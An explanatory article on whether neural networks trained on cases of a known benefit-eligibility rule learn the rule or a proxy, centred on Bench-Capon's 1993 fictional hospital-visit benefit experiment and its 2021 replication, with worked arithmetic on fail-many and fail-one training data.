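# Teaching a machine-learning model a known legal rule, and finding out whether it learned the rule or a proxy

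## How a rule becomes training data, and what counts as a proxy

Many rules of law and public policy are lists of conditions. A person might qualify for a benefit if she has reached a certain age, has paid enough contributions and owns less than a stated sum, and failing any one condition disqualifies her. A machine-learning model can learn to apply such a rule without receiving its text. Developers give it many cases with their answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match. Researchers in the field of AI and law have known since the early 1990s that a model can match nearly all the answers without having learned the rule. It may ignore one of the conditions, or it may rely on a proxy, which is something that correlates with a condition in the data and that the model uses in place of that condition.

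Anyone who has the written rule could program it directly, so there needs to be a reason to teach it to a model. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) gives several. Benefit offices decide many thousands of routine cases. A method that could recover the rule behind those decisions would let an outsider check whether officials follow the legislation, or find out what rule they follow where the legislation leaves them discretion. Before anyone relies on such a method, it needs to be tested on data whose rule the experimenters already know, because otherwise nobody can establish what it found and what it missed. Možina and colleagues concede that artificial cases may not represent real ones very well.

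### Learning from labelled cases

The technique is supervised learning. Google's *Supervised Learning*, an introductory course page, compares each case to a row in a spreadsheet. Most columns hold features, the facts the model uses to predict, which for a benefit claim might be age, savings and marital status. One column holds the label, the recorded answer, such as "eligible" or "not eligible". During training, the model predicts an answer from the features, and the training procedure compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. This happens for every case in the training set, often many times.

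The developer then runs the model on the features of cases that were not used in training and measures its accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer matches the label. Developers commonly split one pile of cases at random into a training set and a test set, here called an ordinary test set, so that the test cases resemble the training cases in every respect except that they are new. An ordinary test set exposes memorising. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a predictor that stores every training case with its label and answers "no" to everything else. It is perfect on the training set but, in the book's example, wrong half the time on new cases. An ordinary test set is much less effective at exposing a proxy, because a proxy that works in one part of the pile also works in the other.

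Many experiments on this subject use small neural networks, which consist of nodes in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the sum through an activation function that determines how strongly the node responds. As University of Virginia Research Computing's *Neural Networks* explains, the weights start as random guesses, and training works backwards from the error at the output to correct them. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) trained networks on claims for an invented welfare benefit, with 64 features per claim. Their smallest network for this task had 64 inputs, 12 hidden nodes and one output node. Even that network has 793 adjustable numbers, none of which is labelled with the legal condition it serves.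 So researchers mostly use a network's answers to carefully chosen cases to judge what it has learned.

### Encoding the rule

The first step is to choose which facts to record. From April 1986 a group at Imperial College London wrote the law on Supplementary Benefit, then the safety net of the British welfare system, as a logic program. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* (Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues) discusses a regulation that frees a claimant from having to be available for work if he regularly and substantially cares for a severely disabled person. A programmer can record this care as a single yes-or-no fact, or split it into who cares for whom and how disabled the second person is. The group's policy was to use the least detail the rest of the legislation allows. A model that learns from cases is trained only on the recorded facts, so if nobody recorded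 the facts behind a condition, the model can approximate that condition only through a proxy.

Next, vague terms have to become measurable, so "elderly" becomes "aged 65 or over". Officials do this routinely, but not always in the same way. In the American food benefit SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program), an elderly person is someone aged 60 or older as of the last day of the month, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *B-430, Households with Elderly Members or Members with a Disability*. The manual for Supplementary Benefit clerks reduced "severely disabled" to whether a person was entitled to Attendance Allowance, another benefit, or met the criteria for certain attendance expenses. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2026), in *Engineering the law-machine learning translation problem*, point out that a law often permits several valid measures of the same obligation,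 some legally more adequate than others.

Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the wording of the rule, so nobody can settle it by looking at the data alone. In the disability example, receiving a disability benefit is itself the legal test under CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The CalFresh Guide explains that a person counts as disabled if she receives one of the listed benefits, and that the local office cannot decide for itself that she is disabled. A model that relies on benefit receipt under this rule has learned the condition. The same feature would be a proxy under a rule that depended directly on the disability.

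With the facts and measures in place, the encoder writes the conditions as a function. For an imaginary grant with two conditions it might be:

*r*(*x*) = eligible if age(*x*) ≥ 65 and savings(*x*) ≤ £3,000; otherwise not eligible.

Here *x* is a case and *r* is the rule. Real legislation is harder to encode. Supplementary Benefit law defined full-time work as at least 35 hours a week, subject to exceptions, and one exception covered people "working within the meaning of" the same paragraph it qualified. When Bench-Capon and colleagues encoded this in the straightforward way, the definition was circular. When they removed the circularity, no one could satisfy the exception. They eventually gave the same phrase different readings in two places. An encoded rule is therefore already an interpretation of the law, and a model found to have "learned the rule" has learned that interpretation.

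The last decision is how to sample the cases. A program that generates them draws values for each feature, applies *r* and records the label, but someone has to specify how often each kind of case should occur. In the data that Možina and colleagues used, half the cases satisfy every condition. Each of the others was generated to fail one chosen condition, with the remaining conditions left to chance, so an ineligible case may fail several at once. Steging and colleagues also generated data in which every ineligible case fails exactly one. Both datasets follow the same rule and are labelled correctly, but they differ in how often a single condition determines the label. This greatly affects which conditions a model can ignore and still label most cases correctly.

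### Computed labels and copied labels

Labels computed from *r* are correct by construction. Most real datasets instead take their labels from past decisions, so each label records what an official or a judge did, including any mistakes. For SNAP, USDA (2026), the federal department in charge, reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, counting overpayments and underpayments together. That rate covers errors in benefit amounts as well as eligibility, so it is not the share of yes-or-no labels that are wrong. It does show that recorded decisions can deviate from the rule by far more than the one or two percentage points that often separate a good model from a bad one.

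Past decisions may also follow a rule that no longer applies. Georgia runs a simplified version of SNAP for older households, and the Georgia Department of Human Services' *3725 Senior Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (Senior SNAP)* gives three age limits for 2026: 60 until February 1, 66 from February 2 to April 30, and 65 from May 1. A woman of 65 living alone would meet the age condition in January, miss it in March and meet it again in June. All three decisions would be correct, but if a model were trained on the year's files without the date as a feature, its training data would contain contradictory labels for the same facts.

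Scattered errors in the labels make the rule harder to learn, but consistent errors are worse because they amount to a different rule, which a model can learn perfectly well. Možina and colleagues mention the suspicion that in some areas of law the rule in practice differs systematically from the rule in theory. Labels copied from past decisions are the right material for a researcher who wants to uncover actual practice, but a hazard for a developer who wants the model to apply the statute.

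### Accuracy measured against the rule

It helps to state the problem exactly. Let *r* be the rule, *f* the trained model and *D* the case distribution, which fixes how likely each sort of case is to turn up. Then

accuracy of *f* = probability, for a case *x* drawn from *D*, that *f*(*x*) = *r*(*x*).

Accuracy is one minus the error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define as the probability that a model gives a wrong answer on a random case from *D*. Each mistake is therefore weighted by how often *D* produces the case. If a group of cases makes up a share ε of *D*, getting all of them right rather than all of them wrong changes accuracy by at most ε. When *D* rarely produces the cases that would distinguish a condition from its proxy, accuracy is very weak evidence of which one the model uses.

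Suppose a travel discount goes to everyone aged 65 or over, but a model relies on whether the claimant receives a state pension. The two criteria give the same result in 980 of 1,000 claims.

| Claimant | Claims | Rule | Model using the pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, receives a pension | 500 | eligible | eligible |
| Under 65, receives no pension | 480 | not eligible | not eligible |
| 65 or over, receives no pension | 20 | eligible | not eligible |

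The model scores 98% overall but 0% on the 20 claims where age and pension give different answers. A model that had learned the age condition but made random errors on one claim in fifty would also score about 98% overall, but it would score about 98% on those 20 claims too.

The third row is plausible. The United Kingdom's State Pension age is rising from 66 to 67 between April 2026 and March 2028, according to the government guide *How the State Pension works*, so a 65-year-old is still too young to draw the pension. Older people may not be receiving it either. According to *How it works*, the official guidance on deferral, a pension not claimed at State Pension age is deferred automatically. In all 20 of the example's mistakes, the model would refuse the discount to someone entitled to it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) summarises research on spurious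 correlations that finds the same pattern in many settings, with high average accuracy but unacceptably poor results for particular subgroups.

A small test set can miss the difference between the model and the rule entirely. If a developer draws 100 claims at random from this distribution, there is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none of the telling claims is among them, and the pension model then scores 100%. The 98% figure also applies only to this distribution. As the pension age goes up, more people over 65 have no pension. If their share of the claims grows from 20 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,000, the accuracy of the same model under the same rule drops to 94%.

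### Four different faults

Steging and colleagues use "rationale" to mean the knowledge that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. A model's rationale is sound if it matches the conditions of the rule. It can fail to match in several ways, which need different remedies.

A model may ignore one of a rule's conditions without anyone noticing. The grant discussed earlier requires an age of 65 and savings of no more than £3,000. Suppose a model approves every claimant over 65, whatever her savings. This error goes unnoticed if wealthy older claimants are rare in the data. It also goes unnoticed if the wealthy claimants in the data are mostly under 65, because the age condition rejects them anyway. In that second case, the rule's own age condition, rather than an outside feature, is the proxy for the savings condition. This happens more easily when a rule has more conditions.

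In the pension example, the fault is that the model uses a substitute feature that tracks age instead of age itself. Its answers are still correct in most cases. Deleting the feature may help, although the model could then use another one that tracks age.

A model can use the right fact but learn the wrong threshold. In the 1993 experiment with a fictional hospital-visit benefit, some networks put pensionable age at 45 for women and 50 for men, where the rule had 60 and 65. These errors fall between the learned threshold and the true one, so test cases on either side of the true threshold reveal them quickly.

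The labels may themselves be a proxy for the rule. Suppose the clerks who decided the 1,000 discount claims never asked for a birth certificate and only checked whether the claimant drew a pension. If their decisions are used as labels, the labels are wrong for all 20 claimants in the third row. A model that relies on the pension then scores 100%, while one that applies the actual rule scores 98%, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the wrong model. More data labelled the same way won't fix this, and neither will a better test built from the same labels. Someone has to relabel the claims by applying the rule itself.

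### Shortcut learning

What the pension model does is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its present meaning by defining a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper says that it groups known problems under one heading. Machine-learning researchers already wrote about dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, and animal psychologists about unintended cue learning. One anecdote in the paper concerns rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze apart but were smelling the paint.

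In their own small demonstration, they trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout well, but when they moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the locations. At least three decision rules fit the original pictures (shape, number of white pixels, location), and no test on pictures of the same kind can tell them apart. The training pictures also gave no indication of which rule was intended. In the pension data, by contrast, twenty claims contradict the proxy, which gives the model a weak reason to prefer age.

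Legal rules are useful for studying whether a model has learned a rule or a proxy, because the right answers can be computed. Geirhos and colleagues remark that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise. Nobody can write down, for example, exactly what makes something in a picture a cow. The rule for a benefit with measurable conditions is already written down, so anyone can compute the right answer to any case, including cases that no claimant has ever presented, and can build cases on which a condition and its proxy disagree.

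Even with newer methods, text classifiers can reach high benchmark accuracy while relying on surface patterns that have nothing to do with the task, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note in *UNMASK*. They add that a pattern may correlate with the label in the data without the trained model using it. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on the collection may not rely on the word. To test for reliance, they made small edits that removed a suspect pattern but kept the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the prediction changed. They confirmed that one language model, BERT, relied on nine of ten suspect patterns, and that another, RoBERTa, relied on only six, although both were trained on the same data.

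So the 980 agreeing claims show only that a proxy is available. To find out whether a model uses it, someone has to vary pension receipt while keeping age fixed and see whether the model's answers change. Feature-attribution tools such as SHAP and LIME, which score how much each input contributed to an output, test this less directly.

### Open texture

All of this assumes a function *r* with an answer for every case, but some legal terms do not supply one. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this property open texture in 1961. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, he distinguished a core of settled meaning in any legal concept from a penumbra of doubt around it. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but its wording does not settle whether it covers a child's pedal car. On Hart's account, which *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) takes up, precedents then fill these gaps,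 as each past decision indicates how to resolve the next dispute on the same point.

Legislators often use terms like "reasonable" or "unconscionable" deliberately, to give courts discretion. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can break such terms down into well-defined factors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes tax, financial regulation and data protection as areas of law that code can handle, and constitutional interpretation as one it can't.

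Replacing "elderly" with "aged 65 or over" removes the term's open texture by stipulation. Accuracy then measures agreement with the replacement, so a model can score 100% and still misapply the law if the replacement is a poor reading of the statute. Without such a replacement, the labels have to come from people who have decided cases, in the hope that a model will learn from their decisions what the wording leaves open. In 1993, Trevor Bench-Capon tested whether neural networks could do this, using an invented benefit whose conditions he knew completely.

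## The 1993 experiment with a fictional hospital-visit benefit

In the early 1990s neural networks were fashionable in AI and law because they were expected to save labour. Other ways of handling open texture needed an expert to analyse the disputed concept, whereas a network seemed to need only decided cases. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) tested whether a network would classify new cases correctly, and whether it would do so on grounds that a lawyer could accept. He knew benefit rules from his earlier work at the Department of Health and Social Security. According to the University of Liverpool, where he taught computer science, he spent six years in the department's policy and computer branches before he joined the research on legislation at Imperial College.

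Bench-Capon invented the benefit so that he would know the right grounds for every decision and could generate cases with whatever properties he needed. But its six conditions are sharply defined, so they have no open texture. He replied that the problem looks open-textured to anyone who has the cases but not the conditions, and he reported broadly identical results from similar experiments in which he blurred the sharp lines. His reply covers vagueness at the edge of a condition, but not courts that change what a concept means over time, which no fixed set of conditions can imitate.

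### The six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, and a claimant has to meet all six conditions. Bench-Capon chose them to represent the range of conditions found in real benefits. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, which he wrote thirty years later with Steging, Renooij and a third co-author, lists the conditions by how hard he had expected them to be for networks to learn, easiest first.

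| Condition | Features | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is the patient's spouse | 1 | One fact must be true |
| The claimant is not absent from the UK | 1 | One fact must be false |
| The claimant's capital is no more than £3,000 | 1 | A number must stay within a threshold |
| The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years | 5 | Enough facts must be true, no matter which |
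| The claimant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man | 2 | The threshold depends on another feature |
| The hospital is within 50 miles for an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles for an out-patient | 2 | The direction of the test depends on another feature |

In symbols, the last two conditions are:

age condition = (woman and age ≥ 60) or (man and age ≥ 65)

distance condition = (in-patient and distance < 50) or (out-patient and distance ≥ 50)

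Sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65. Under the distance condition, a nearby hospital helps the claim if the patient is staying there and defeats it otherwise. Neither the distance nor the type of patient alone gives any information about whether the claimant meets the condition. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR. *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law* (Aikenhead, 1996) gives it as the classic example of a problem that the simplest networks cannot learn. Networks with a hidden layer can represent it, and all of Bench-Capon's had at least one.

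Encoding even this tidy rule as a formula changed it slightly. A claimant with exactly £3,000 qualifies under the rule's wording but not under the formula in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, which excludes anyone with £3,000 or more.

The conditions use 12 features in total. Bench-Capon added 52 more that had no effect on eligibility, which gave each case 64. A developer who doesn't know the rule has to supply every available fact, so Bench-Capon tested whether the irrelevant features would make the results worse and found that they made little difference.

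### The cases and the networks

A LISP program produced 2,400 training cases. Half were eligible, with values drawn at random from the ranges that satisfy each condition. The other 1,200 were ineligible. The program made 200 of them fail each of the six conditions and drew their remaining values at random from the full range. In these "fail-many" data, a claimant built to fail the spouse condition might also fail others by being 30 years old, abroad and rich. The same program, started from a different random number, produced 2,000 more cases as an ordinary test set.

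Bench-Capon trained three networks on these cases. One had a single hidden layer of 12 nodes, another had two, of 24 and 6 nodes, and the largest had three, of 24, 10 and 3. Each had one output node, where 1 meant entitled and 0 meant not entitled. He also tried other shapes and found that shape mattered little.

On the ordinary test set, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, in order of size, which is 15, 22 and 25 mistakes in 2,000 cases. Bench-Capon thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application, and someone with only the test set would have had no reason to look further.

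### Claimants of any age, hospitals at any distance

He then made up claimants who met every condition except, possibly, the one on age. They were men and women aged from 0 to 100, in steps of five years, and he plotted each network's output against age. A network that had learned the age condition would output 0 for women under 60 and men under 65, and 1 for everyone else.

The networks with one and two hidden layers output a value close to 1 even at very low ages, regardless of sex, so they would have granted a pensioner's benefit to a child who met the other conditions. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age and sex, but it accepted claimants who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest score on the ordinary test. When Bench-Capon varied the distance in the same way, all three networks output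 a value close to 1 at every distance.

The networks reached about 99% accuracy while treating two of the six conditions as if every claimant met them, although the largest network responded to age in a rough way. Bench-Capon had expected these two conditions to be the hardest.

### How four conditions do the work of six

This happens because ineligible claimants in fail-many data usually fail more than one condition, so the other conditions act as a proxy for the missing one, as age did for savings in the imaginary grant.

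Bench-Capon worked out how far this can go. Imagine a model that applies *k* of the rule's *n* conditions exactly and assumes that claimants meet all the others. It never refuses an eligible claimant. It wrongly accepts an ineligible one only if two things are true of her: the program built her to fail a condition that the model doesn't apply, and she happens to meet every condition that it does apply. The share of ineligible cases built to fail one of the other conditions is (*n* − *k*)/*n*. If each condition left to chance holds half the time, the probability of meeting all *k* is (1/2) to the power of *k*. Therefore

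missed share of ineligible cases = ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (1/2)^*k*.

With six conditions and 1,200 ineligible cases, the steps are easy to follow:

- A model that applies only the spouse condition catches the 200 cases built to fail it. Of the other 1,000, half fail it by chance, so the model misses 500.
- With two conditions it catches 400 outright. The other 800 halve twice, and it misses 200.
- With three it catches 600 outright. The other 600 halve three times, and it misses 75.
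- With four it catches 800 outright. The other 400 halve four times, and it misses 25.

Twenty-five mistakes in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of just under 99%, very close to what the networks achieved. A model that starts by approving everybody scores 50%. Adding the first condition raises its accuracy by 29 percentage points, but adding the fifth and sixth raises it by only one point in total. Once four conditions are in place, a network has hardly any errors left from which to learn about age or distance.

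To check the analysis, Bench-Capon ran the same networks on fail-one data, in which every ineligible claimant fails exactly one of the six conditions. The networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

The same model can be scored on both kinds of data, if half the cases are eligible in each:

| Conditions applied exactly | Accuracy on fail-many data | Accuracy on fail-one data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
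| 2 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

A network that had learned four of the conditions exactly would have scored 83.3% on the fail-one test. The trained networks scored well below that, so they had learned less of the rule. Their fail-one scores match what a network would get by knowing three conditions, but knowing three should give only 96.9% on fail-many data, and the trained networks did better than that.

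The likely reason is that "half the time" is a simplification. If it were right, the average ineligible claimant would fail 3.5 conditions, but Steging and colleagues give the average in the 1993 data as 4.1. They also print the value ranges for their own version of the data, which followed the original as closely as they could manage. With those ranges, only 19% of randomly generated claimants have paid enough contributions and only 30% have little enough capital. A model that applied just the contribution, capital and spouse conditions would then get about 17 cases in 2,400 wrong on fail-many data, a score of 99.3%, and would score 75% on fail-one data. The networks scored roughly the same. We can't tell from the scores whether the networks had learned three conditions properly or several of them in part, but the scores suggest that Bench-Capon's arithmetic, if anything, understated how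 much of a rule a model can miss.

### Retraining on fail-one data

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks from scratch on 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 that failed exactly one condition, again with 200 for each condition. Two of the networks converged, meaning that their answers came close enough to the labels for training to finish. The network with three hidden layers did not converge and never got much above 80%.

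| Network | Training data | Ordinary test | Fail-one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | fail-many | 99.25% | 72.25% |
| One hidden layer | fail-one | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two hidden layers | fail-many | 98.90% | 76.67% |
| Two hidden layers | fail-one | 99.00% | 98.08% |

Retraining barely changed the results on the ordinary test. In 2,000 cases, the smaller network made 15 mistakes both before and after retraining, and the larger network's mistakes fell from 22 to 20. Both networks improved by more than 20 points on the fail-one test.

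Developers should use a fail-one test if they can build one. But a developer who split a single set of cases into training and test sets would have seen scores of about 99% with fail-many data and about 98% with fail-one data, so the sounder network, the one trained on fail-one data, would have scored slightly lower.

The plots improved too, though the thresholds were still wrong. The retrained network learned the five-year difference between the sexes but put both age thresholds 15 years too low, at 45 and 50. Its distance threshold was almost exact for in-patients, but it began to accept out-patients at about 40 miles instead of the required 50.

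A rough calculation shows that a 15-year error is consistent with a score of 98%. Suppose the 200 claimants built to fail on age are spread evenly over all the ages below the threshold. About a quarter of them are then within 15 years of it, so the network wrongly accepts some 48 people, or 2% of the 2,400 cases, which is about all of its error on fail-one data. On fail-many data, the mistake shows only when such a claimant also meets the other five conditions. On the half-the-time assumption, that happens once or twice in 2,400 cases.

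Bench-Capon did not explain why the ages came out so low, but he remarked that a network is more likely to identify a condition correctly when more of its training cases lie near the boundary. His training set had only those 48 or so claimants in the 15 years below pensionable age. A shortage of cases was probably part of the cause, since networks trained on 50,000 fail-one cases in the 2021 replication got both ages right.

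He knew the second rationale was better than the first only because he knew the rule. The raw weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the 52 useless features, and when he ran a network in reverse to see which features it used, distance and patient type did not stand out. A developer who did not know the rule's conditions would not have known which of the two kinds of training data she had, or that there was a problem to look for.

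### Whether real claimants resemble the data

Bench-Capon said that his arithmetic "proves little", since it rests on assumptions about how often conditions fail together. Aikenhead argued that a network generalises from the statistics of its training cases, so those cases must be representative if the network is to reflect how real cases are decided. Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, advised developers not to train on hypothetical cases at all, and listed Bench-Capon's experiment among those that used only hypothetical cases. The data are unrealistic, since ages in the random part of the population are drawn evenly from 0 to 100, which gives as many seven-year-olds as seventy-year-olds.

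The invented benefit's conditions are more realistic. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) writes out the eligibility rules for SNAP as a set of yes-or-no conditions. A household may have up to $4,250 in assets if it includes an elderly or disabled member, and up to $2,750 otherwise. This threshold depends on another feature, as pensionable age does in the invented benefit.

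Bench-Capon argued that people tend to claim a benefit only if they think they have some chance of getting it. Those who are refused should therefore fail only one or two of the six conditions, and by a small margin. Real files would then look more like the fail-one data, from which the networks learned a better rationale. He didn't consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

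His formula can be adapted for claims in which refused claimants meet each condition left to chance 90% of the time instead of half the time. If half the claims are still eligible, a model that applies four of the six conditions exactly then scores 89% rather than 99%. An ordinary test on such claims would give a much clearer warning that the model had not learned the whole rule.

But most people who choose sensibly whether to claim will also qualify. Suppose nine claims in ten are eligible and the rest fail exactly one condition each, spread evenly over the six. The same model, which ignores two conditions, is then wrong on a third of the ineligible claims and still scores 96.7%. The failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Most people know their own age and roughly when they can draw a pension, so very few would fail on age, and a model could ignore age with almost no effect on its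 score. A missing condition might therefore be about as hard to detect with realistic claims as with Bench-Capon's artificial ones, though for a different reason.

The objection does mean that the gap between 99% and 74% in the 1993 figures does not show how far a deployed system would fall short. Bench-Capon claimed only that a network can perform very well without using all the significant conditions, and a single example, even an artificial one, is enough to show that.

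### Why teach a network a rule that anyone could program

Hunter also objected to training a network on a rule that is already known. A developer could train a network on prototypical cases until it learned that drunk drivers lose their licences, but she could also write the rule in one line of code, which would run faster and could provide reasons for its results. In his view, generating thousands of hypothetical cases from the rule changes nothing, because the network still ends up simulating the rule. Aikenhead asked why, if an expert has to supply the rules for the program that generates the cases in Bench-Capon's experiment, those rules shouldn't go straight into a conventional reasoning system.

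Hunter and Aikenhead are right about a law firm or benefit office that has a complete rule, but they overlook what the rule was for in this experiment. Bench-Capon used it as an answer key to check what his network had learned, and was not proposing to pay benefits with the network. Elsewhere in the same article, Aikenhead relies on Bench-Capon's result to support the point that nobody can be sure of rules extracted from a network without prior knowledge of the field. Other researchers, including Možina and colleagues, have since used the invented claims in the same way to test rule-learning programs.

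Bench-Capon himself raised a version of the objection that this reply doesn't answer. Developers needed to know the conditions to build the remedy that worked, fail-one training data, and to make the plots that exposed the fault. Networks had appealed to lawyers because they seemed not to require such knowledge. Bench-Capon observed that once a developer has to supply it, the work begins to resemble building a conventional rule-based system. Developers need some knowledge of the rule to check the network, but if they know the whole rule they don't need the network.

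Many developers know only part of the rule, and the method is useful to them. Suppose a developer knows only that a benefit is meant for pensioners. She can take claims that the office rightly approved, change the claimant's age to 30 and see whether the model still approves them. If it does, she can label the altered claims as refusals and add them to the training data. She doesn't need to know the other five conditions, because a rightly approved claim already meets them. But she can't test for a condition she hasn't thought of.

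## The 2021 replication and test sets for single conditions

Bench-Capon reported one result per network, using training sets of 2,400 cases and now long outdated software. Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 to check whether a better training method or a larger training set would remove the fault he found. They also turned his plots of age and distance into test sets for scoring a network on a single condition.

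The 2021 researchers kept the shapes of the three networks from the 1993 paper. That paper does not give the other settings, so they chose the sigmoid activation function, the most common at the time. They trained the networks with Adam, a current algorithm, using the software library scikit-learn. They were not trying to build the best possible classifier. Since the generated cases differ from run to run, they repeated the whole process 50 times for each setting, from generating the data to testing the networks, and averaged the scores. They did this with training sets of 2,400 cases, as in 1993, and again with 50,000.

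### Building a test for one condition

Steging's seminar slides, *Responsible AI*, give an example of an eligible claimant. She is 84, has paid four of her five contributions, has £1,569 and is in the UK, and her spouse is an out-patient at a hospital 74 miles away. If only her age changes, she remains eligible down to 60 and is ineligible below that. A network that ignores age will wrongly approve her below 60 too, for example at 10.

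The Age-Gender test set consists of 40,000 claimants. Their ages go up in steps of five, and each combination of age and sex occurs 1,000 times. The program fills in the remaining features with random values that satisfy the other five conditions. The Patient-Distance test set works the same way, with distances in steps of five for in-patients and out-patients.

Of the 40 combinations of age and sex, 17 qualify, so a network that approves everybody scores 42.5% on the Age-Gender set and one that refuses everybody scores 57.5%. On the Patient-Distance set, both score 50%. A score of 60% for age is therefore poor, barely better than refusing every claimant.

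### The scores

The networks with one, two and three hidden layers performed similarly in most settings. These are the averages for one hidden layer, with blind approval for comparison:

| Training data | Ordinary test (fail-many) | Fail-one test | Age-Gender | Patient-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always "eligible" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| 2,400 fail-many | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
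| 2,400 fail-one | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 fail-many | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 fail-one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

With 2,400 fail-many cases, the distance score stayed close to 50% in all 50 runs (standard deviation 0.09 points), so the networks approved almost everyone at every distance. On age, they did worse than a network that refuses everyone would.

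Training on 50,000 fail-many cases cut the errors on the ordinary test from about one in 100 to one in 500, but across the three networks it raised the scores for age only to between 60% and 65%, and those for distance only to between 64% and 67%. A developer with only the ordinary test would have thought the problem nearly solved. Training on the same number of fail-one cases raised the scores for both conditions to between 96% and 99%.

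Retraining on a small dataset worked less well than it had in 1993. The networks trained on 2,400 fail-one cases scored about 90% on the fail-one test, compared with 98% for Bench-Capon's, and they lost about three points on the ordinary test, where his had lost none. The difference is hard to explain without his settings. The loss matters in practice because a developer who compared the two small-data networks on the ordinary test would choose the one that ignores distance, which scored 99% against the other's 96%.

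### Why twenty times more data helped so little

The value ranges that Steging and colleagues print allow a calculation of how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring both age and distance. Suppose it applies the other four conditions exactly. There are 32 possible patterns of paid and unpaid contributions, and six of them have at least four paid years. Half of all random claimants are the patient's spouse and half are in the UK. Capital is anywhere from £0 to £10,000 with equal probability, so 30% have less than £3,000. The chance that a random claimant meets all four conditions is

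6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.30 ≈ 1.4%.

As in Bench-Capon's arithmetic, the model can go wrong only on claimants built to fail a condition that it ignores, here age or distance. They are a third of the ineligible half, or a sixth of all cases, and the model approves 1.4% of them:

error = 1/6 × 1.4% ≈ 0.23%, so accuracy ≈ 99.77%.

Under Bench-Capon's simpler assumption that each condition holds half the time, a model with four conditions would be just under 99% accurate. The networks trained on 50,000 fail-many cases had average accuracies between 99.78% and 99.80%. The ranges imply that an ineligible claimant fails 4.0 conditions on average, which is close to the 4.1 reported for the 1993 data.

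In a training set of 50,000, an error of 0.23% amounts to about 117 claimants. Once a network has learned the other four conditions, those 117 are its only remaining evidence about age and distance. More than half of them fail on both, so the network can refuse them by learning either condition. Only about 29 fail on age alone and 22 on distance alone. A fail-one set of the same size has 4,167 of each. To get that many from fail-many cases, a developer would need about seven million cases for age and over nine million for distance.

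So collecting more data of the same kind adds informative cases, but their share of the data stays the same, and so does the tiny improvement in accuracy that a network can gain from them.

### Two conditions instead of six

Steging and colleagues also tested whether these small networks could learn the age and distance conditions at all. They reduced the benefit to those two conditions and removed the 52 irrelevant features. This left four features, and they trained the networks on 50,000 cases. This time fail-many data were enough. The networks scored between 99.7% and 99.9% on age and about 98% on distance, and fail-one data improved the distance score by at most one percentage point.

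The networks could therefore learn both conditions, including the "exclusive or" in the distance condition. The difference is that ignoring either one now lowers accuracy far more than it did with six conditions. A claimant built to fail on age now meets the only other condition half the time, so a model that ignores age loses 12.5 points of ordinary accuracy. A model that ignores distance loses 9.5 points, because 38% of random claimants are of pensionable age. With six conditions, a model that applied all the others would lose about 0.06 points by ignoring age and 0.04 by ignoring distance.

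The number of claimants who fail on one condition alone, calculated from the same ranges, can be set beside the scores of the networks with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Fail only on age | Age-Gender | Fail only on distance | Patient-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 fail-many | about 1 | 52.1% | about 1 | 50.1% |
| 50,000 fail-many | 29 | 60.2% | 22 | 64.4% |
| 2,400 fail-one | 200 | 86.4% | 200 | 85.8% |
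| 50,000 fail-one | 4,167 | 98.5% | 4,167 | 97.2% |
| 50,000 fail-many, two conditions | 6,250 | 99.7% | about 4,770 | 97.8% |

The scores rise with these counts, not with the size of the training set. The networks learned far more about age and distance from the 2,400 fail-one cases than from 50,000 fail-many cases.

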